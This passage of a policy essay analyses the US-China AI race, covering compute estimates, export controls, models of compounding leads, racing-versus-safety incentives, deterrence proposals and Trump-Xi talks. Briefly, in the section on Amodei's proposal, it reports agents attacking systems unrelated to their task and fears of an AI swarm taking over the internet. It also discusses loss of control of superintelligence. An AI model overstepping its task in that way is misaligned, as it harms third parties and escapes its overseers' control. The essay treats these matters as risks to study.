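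Cottier and Bye estimate that the Chinese data centre at Horinger has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

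A country could make up for small sites by having many of them, so chip production is a better guide to its total computing power. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. In 2026 Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory beside an AI chip that supply it with data. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly three times to nine over the same period, because Huawei can't get the machines needed to make more advanced chips.

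Chinese companies have made up much of their shortfall in computing power by renting it abroad. The Russian trade site ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), cites a South China Morning Post report that they would use the equivalent of a million H100s in foreign data centres in 2026, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. All the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026 were equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, on Cottier and Bye's figures. Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia compute from data centres outside China, and that compute was vital to training Kimi K3, the predecessor of the model that came within 64 days of the frontier. The November rule against remote access could therefore hurt Chinese companies more than any earlier control, if officials can enforce it. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia,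 Parekh writes.

### Whether chip controls slowed China or helped it

The controls have limited how much compute China has. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, calculated that three million H200 chips in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Chinese industry leaders also played down the prospect of overtaking the US, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). The controls have had much less effect on the quality of China's best models, partly because Chinese companies got around the shortage by renting compute, smuggling chips and distilling other companies' models.

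There is also good evidence of substitution. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek disclosed that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial traffic from its customers (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). During a two-hour sample, the system typically began to answer in 277 milliseconds, although most of its input was already cached, which makes the job easier. DeepSeek published the software, so other companies can use it too.

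Training a model is harder than running one because thousands of chips have to work in sync for weeks. Huawei says it completed the main training of a 505-billion-parameter model on its own chips, as reported in Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026). A Huawei-led team also did the later stages of training for DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on at least 1,000 Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Neither case shows that China can train a frontier model entirely on domestic chips. Moonshot's reliance on Nvidia suggests that China's best developers still preferred not to try in mid-2026.

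Software used to be a strong reason for developers to prefer Western chips. Epoch AI described the tools for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and expected developers to keep training on Western chips where they could. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) now call Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek's engineers improved the software because they couldn't buy enough Nvidia chips, much as supporters of chip sales to China had warned.

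Huawei would have tried to replace Nvidia even without the 2022 export controls, because Beijing already wanted self-sufficiency. The controls gave Huawei captive customers but also kept it from making enough chips for them. In September 2026 it shelved the worldwide launch of its AI chips because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The controls have probably given the US more time, but also a stronger competitor later. They would look worse if China solved its manufacturing problem around 2030, because it would then have plenty of electricity for its chips. Yew and Wen think China's power build-out could help it narrow the gap (2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*).

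### Whether a lead compounds

Some people think that even a short lead could turn into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so great that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. They expect AI to speed up AI research, so that whoever is ahead improves faster. A simple model, which is only illustrative, shows when this would happen. Let A be a country's AI capability, and suppose that it grows according to

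dA/dt = cAᵖ

Here c sets the overall speed, and p sets how strongly existing AI helps to build better AI. Suppose that China follows the same curve as the US three months later. Whatever the value of p, China stays three months behind, because it reaches every level three months after the US does. But the ratio between their capabilities depends on p:

- If p is below 1, progress slows in percentage terms and the ratio shrinks towards 1. The US stays three months ahead, but three months come to mean very little.
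- If p equals 1, capability doubles at regular intervals and the ratio stays the same. With a doubling every four months, a three-month lag is a ratio of about 1.7 (2 to the power ¾) and a seven-month lag is about 3.4.
- If p is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last and the ratio grows without limit. With p = 2, the curve becomes vertical at a definite date. A three-month lead makes the US 1.25 times as capable a year before that date, twice as capable three months before and four times as capable one month before.

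AI capability cannot grow without limit, so a shortage of chips, energy or ideas would eventually make it level off. China would then reach the same plateau three months after the US. On these assumptions, a short lead would give the US an enormous advantage only briefly, and the US would have to use it before China caught up.

The ratios also depend on how one measures capability. The same progress can look linear when measured in benchmark points and exponential when measured by the length of the tasks a model can finish. Measuring the lag in months avoids this problem but doesn't show what the leader can do with that time.

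Unequal compute makes the two countries advance at different speeds. If American capability doubles every four months and Chinese capability every six, a three-month lag becomes seven months after a year and keeps growing. Copying limits the lag, because a follower has more to copy the further behind it is. If China also closes 10% of the remaining capability gap each month by copying, the lag settles at about 2.6 months with the same doubling times. If China copies half as fast, the lag settles at about 4.4 months, and it grows indefinitely only if copying stops.

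This last version resembles what has happened since early 2025, with China staying a few months behind despite having far less compute. It also explains why a leader might keep its best model private. Rivals can't distil a model they can't query, but the leader can still use it to speed up research. If American laboratories stop releasing their strongest systems, the past few years may be a poor guide to how long a lead can last.

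Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applied similar reasoning to whole economies in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). Davidson asked whether a country could come to produce nearly all the world's output without conquering anyone. If every economy grows at the same steady rate, each country's share stays fixed, so none can. But once AI and robots can replace human workers, a larger economy may grow faster than a smaller one, as when p is above 1, and the leading country would pull away. Davidson also considered a leader that claims resources in space before others can reach them.

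The argument is sound if its assumptions hold, but it requires much more than a better model. An economy that doubles quickly needs factories, mines and power stations, which take longer to build and copy than software. China makes more manufactured goods than any other country and generates more than twice as much electricity as the US. If the size of the physical economy decides which country pulls away, it might not be the US. The leader's rivals could also pool their resources, and the leader would then have to outgrow all of them combined.

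### Being first or spreading it widely

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first matters so much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studied three industrial revolutions and concluded that countries gained most from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, by spreading them through the whole economy. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the US became the leading economic power, helped by large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who used new machine tools in many industries. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and important kinds of chips, but it never overtook the US, where more people had the skills to use computers across the economy.

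On this view, a few months' lead in models matters less than training enough people to use them. That doesn't necessarily favour China, which Ding earlier found to be much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. But Chinese open-weight models are cheap and easy to adapt. Parekh notes that in 2026 they handled more text than American models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many models. OpenRouter serves a small and price-conscious part of the market, so this is only weak evidence about the wider economy.

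Ding's cases apply best to a technology that takes decades to change an economy. If AI can soon do most AI research, a leader might gain a large advantage before slower adoption had time to matter, and history has no example of that. Ding's argument seems more convincing for ordinary economic growth than for the short, explosive contest that Davidson describes.

The Trump administration hasn't settled whether it expects a lasting lead. NSPM-11 promises an enduring advantage, but the Action Plan calls the risks in American models "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". Both can be true, because the US could stay several months ahead indefinitely while each new ability reached its rivals several months later. This may already be happening with hacking. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) said in June that the cyber agencies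 of the US and its four closest intelligence partners no longer believed that anyone could confine AI's offensive skills to well-meaning users. Such a lead would give the US a few months to use each new ability, or to prepare defences against it, before others had it.

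## Whether dominance is worth seeking

Even a lasting lead may do more harm than good. Critics of the goal argue that racing makes developers careless, that it gives China a reason to attack, that China isn't running the race Washington describes, and that American dominance would be harmful even if the US achieved it. These objections partly conflict, because the usual remedy for careless racing is a bigger lead, which is also what would alarm China most.

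### Racing and safety

Safety work takes staff, time and compute that a developer could use to build a stronger model, so a developer that fears losing the race has a reason to do less of it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is a simple model of this incentive. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a skill level c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. If the AI isn't safe, it causes a disaster and every team gets 0. A team gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's safe win is worth no more to a team than a disaster.

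Suppose that two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth almost s − Δ to the follower, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. The follower accepts defeat only if losing is worth at least as much, so the most safety the leader can afford is

s = Δ/e

or full safety, if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. Doubling the lead cuts it to 60%, and so does halving the enmity.

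In *Racing to the precipice*, extra teams also raise the danger, because the best two are then usually closer together in skill. Giving teams more information about skill levels raises it too. Take two teams with e = 1 and skills drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither knows any skill level, including its own, each chooses s = ½ and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both know everything, the leader chooses only as much safety as its lead, which averages ⅓, and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026), whose model *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises, found that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. This is a concern because American companies now keep their strongest models private.

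The model exaggerates the incentive, since the real contest has no single winner and customers and armies want systems that work reliably. But people seem to behave roughly as it predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants adjusted their choices to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests an American lead could make Chinese developers less careful.

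The best reply is that a larger lead allows more safety, which is already part of the formula. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic thinks tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed using such a lead in an essay of September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had two new worries. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

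- Outside evaluators with employee-like access would work inside each frontier company and check that it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

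Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research. But he also wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China (a passage discussed in Bauschard 2026, *The Race to What?*). A lead of two to ten months is too short for even the one-year delay he wants, unless export controls lengthened the lead or China slowed down too. Others think Amodei's proposal is too generous to Beijing, and Leavy (2026) called it "a gift to China" in a headline for the British site UnHerd.

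A national lead also doesn't give any one company room to be careful. In the model, that room depends on the company's distance from its nearest rival, which for Anthropic is OpenAI. American companies would have to slow down together, which is why Amodei's plan includes an agreement among them. The White House has preferred a looser, voluntary agreement. On 29 September, six AI companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

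Critics doubt that leaders will use their lead to be more cautious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. History mostly supports the critics' doubts. By late 1944 American intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb, yet only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the Manhattan Project for that reason. The US then kept building and testing bombs throughout its four-year monopoly. Biologists did pause some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 until they had agreed on safety rules, but their profession was small and no military was waiting for their results.

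In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei answered that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. He conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A lead lets companies be more cautious, but nothing in Trump's policy would require them to be.

### The danger of provoking China

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the beliefs of people who want to race and try to show that these beliefs are reasons to hold back. They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their argument runs as follows:

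1. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons.
2. States know this, and they value their own survival above everything else.
3. A state that was losing the race would therefore see the leader's project as a threat to its existence, and would have reason to sabotage or attack it before completion.
4. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. The sudden jump in ability that a decisive advantage requires would leave them little time to develop controls.
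5. If the makers kept control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming power over their own country.
6. Both states should therefore prefer that neither builds superintelligence, as long as each can trust the other to hold back.

The leader could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, but then it would have no reason to race. It could try to work in secret, but a project of this size needs conspicuous amounts of power, chips and staff. Or its rivals might hold off attacking because they thought they could still win. That requires a very close race, in which the leader has no time to spare for safety.

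Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so a state should hold back if p is above 1/9. The payoff of 10 is arbitrary, though, and if mutual restraint were worth only 3, p would have to be above 1/2. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the better choice whatever the other state did.

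So the conclusion depends on how bad governments think winning would be. A president or party leader who expected to control the system might not see the concentration of power as a harm. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. If the US thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US doesn't, a US government that cares only about national survival will build it.

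They propose an agreement with inspections and argue that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That looked more plausible in 2024, when they wrote it, than it does now. Companies use the same data centres to serve customers and to build the next generation of models, and commercial models already help with AI research.

The argument also applies to a narrower goal than American policy has had. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from a general technological lead, which they thought most of Washington wanted. NSPM-11's promise of a "decisive" advantage over all adversaries has blurred that distinction. Trump has called AI "super intelligence" since September 2026, but this hasn't blurred the distinction because he uses the term for all kinds of AI.

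Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They agree that a rival would sabotage a bid for AI dominance, and they think the threat of sabotage can keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each great power can spy on the other's AI projects and disable them, first by covert sabotage and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Each knows that a bid for dominance would fail, so neither makes one. To keep such attacks from escalating, governments would announce in advance what would provoke one and build large data centres far from cities.

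This form of deterrence requires clear signals, though not trust. A missile launch is obvious, but a dangerous training run looks much like a harmless one from outside, so a government might strike too late or hit the wrong target. The leader could spread its work over many sites, and copies of a model's weights would survive the bombing of the building where it was trained. The attacked country might also treat the strike as an act of war. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has examined what would have to change for the proposal to meet the conditions for deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites his critique, warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

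China has little reason to take such risks now, because its developers are only a few months behind. But if the US led by two years while AI was speeding up its own development, China might see what Bauschard calls "a closing window". The lead that Anthropic wants for safety would therefore increase the danger that Katzke and Futerman describe, unless the US could convince China that it would not use that lead to disarm or coerce it.

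### Whether China is in the same race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, thinks the race is largely an American narrative. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* he argues that there is little evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. He worries that American leaders could prompt China to try by acting as though it already were, and that talk of a race meanwhile makes regulation and cooperation harder.

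Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how some officials under Biden came to believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, would dominate irreversibly. It also lists defence contracts that technology companies received in the same period. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a general concern in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI became a specific concern that China might gain "unspecified advantages" by reaching AGI first.

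China's government has concentrated on putting AI to use. Its AI+ initiative of August 2025 set targets for adoption, including the use of AI agents and smart devices by more than 70% of the relevant market by 2027, but no date for superintelligence. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company is aiming for AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in September 2025 of going on to superintelligence. China also has military aims, and Anthropic notes that the Chinese armed forces have bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. On this evidence, China competes hard in AI, but its government has not made a single all-out bid for superintelligence. Even Anthropic, which wants a long American lead, dislikes the word "race" because it wrongly implies a finish line.

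Supporters of dominance can reply that China's current intentions are a poor guide, since a government can change its intentions much faster than it can build data centres. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and Harry Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb five months later. China already has skilled developers close to the frontier, and the state could direct them towards superintelligence. This is a good reason for the US to keep its abilities strong and watch China closely, but a weaker reason to proclaim a race, because American actions are among the things most likely to change Chinese intentions. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a Chinese security analyst compared China to someone still sharpening swords while the other side had a machine gun.

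### Power at home and dependence abroad

Katzke and Futerman point out that Aschenbrenner's fear about dictators who no longer need loyal soldiers also applies to the US. A company, project leader or part of the security services that ran the AI system would find a coup much easier. A race makes this danger worse because developers work quickly and secretly, leaving little time for public debate or oversight by Congress. NSPM-11's ban on companies disabling military AI without approval protects the armed forces from a company's whims, but it also removes one of the few outside limits on how a president could use the technology.

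Other countries worry mainly about depending on American AI, and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave them a recent example of the risk. China has made this worry part of its diplomacy. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposed technological monopolies, exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures", and said every country had an equal right to develop AI. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. These statements serve China's interests, since it is the main target of American export controls. China has also used its own control of rare earth minerals to pressure customers.

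American allies have said similar things. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about sixty countries, including France, Canada, Japan and India as well as China, signed a statement calling for avoiding market concentration in AI. The US and Britain declined to sign. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said at Davos in January 2026 that Canada was working with other democracies to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies. Canada still buys American AI, as most allies do.

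The usual reply is that some country will lead, and it had better be a democracy. Anthropic argues that the political system in which developers build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for using it, so elected governments should be responsible for those rules. Many allied governments would probably agree if the only choice were between Washington and Beijing. But American elections make a president answerable to Americans, not to a Canadian hospital that loses its AI system. Like the political case for dominance, the reply supports a lead shared among democracies more than an American one. It also depends on the leading country remaining a democracy, which Katzke and Futerman doubt.

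### Talks between Trump and Xi

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI without limiting it. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. It also said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term for the technology, but the Chinese version of the announcement calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

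The US-China agreement contained no binding limits, and the White House did not want any. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Analysts told CBS News that the summit was still useful because its working groups could keep disputes from escalating (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

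Progress after that was slow. EconoTimes reported in *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) that the alert channel was still under development on 12 November, and that the governments also planned to compare how they test advanced models. Five days later the promised talks had still not taken place, and *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

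Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Xi said that the countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke against global regulation of AI the same day. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but the Chinese account of the meeting doesn't mention one. The US had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting, and analysts told CNA that this would test the truce (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*,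 Ng (2026) expected the two leaders to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Dialogue of this kind is compatible with seeking dominance, because neither country has to slow down to warn the other about an accident. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. A verified limit on the most capable AI systems would be much harder to reconcile with the goal, since it would stop the US from pulling decisively ahead. Anthropic believes that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large, but the Cold War gives some reason to doubt this. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the US had the bomb. The two countries first capped their long-range missiles in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal. If AI follows the same pattern, the US can have its incident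 channel while pursuing dominance, but it will probably get binding limits only by accepting a smaller lead.
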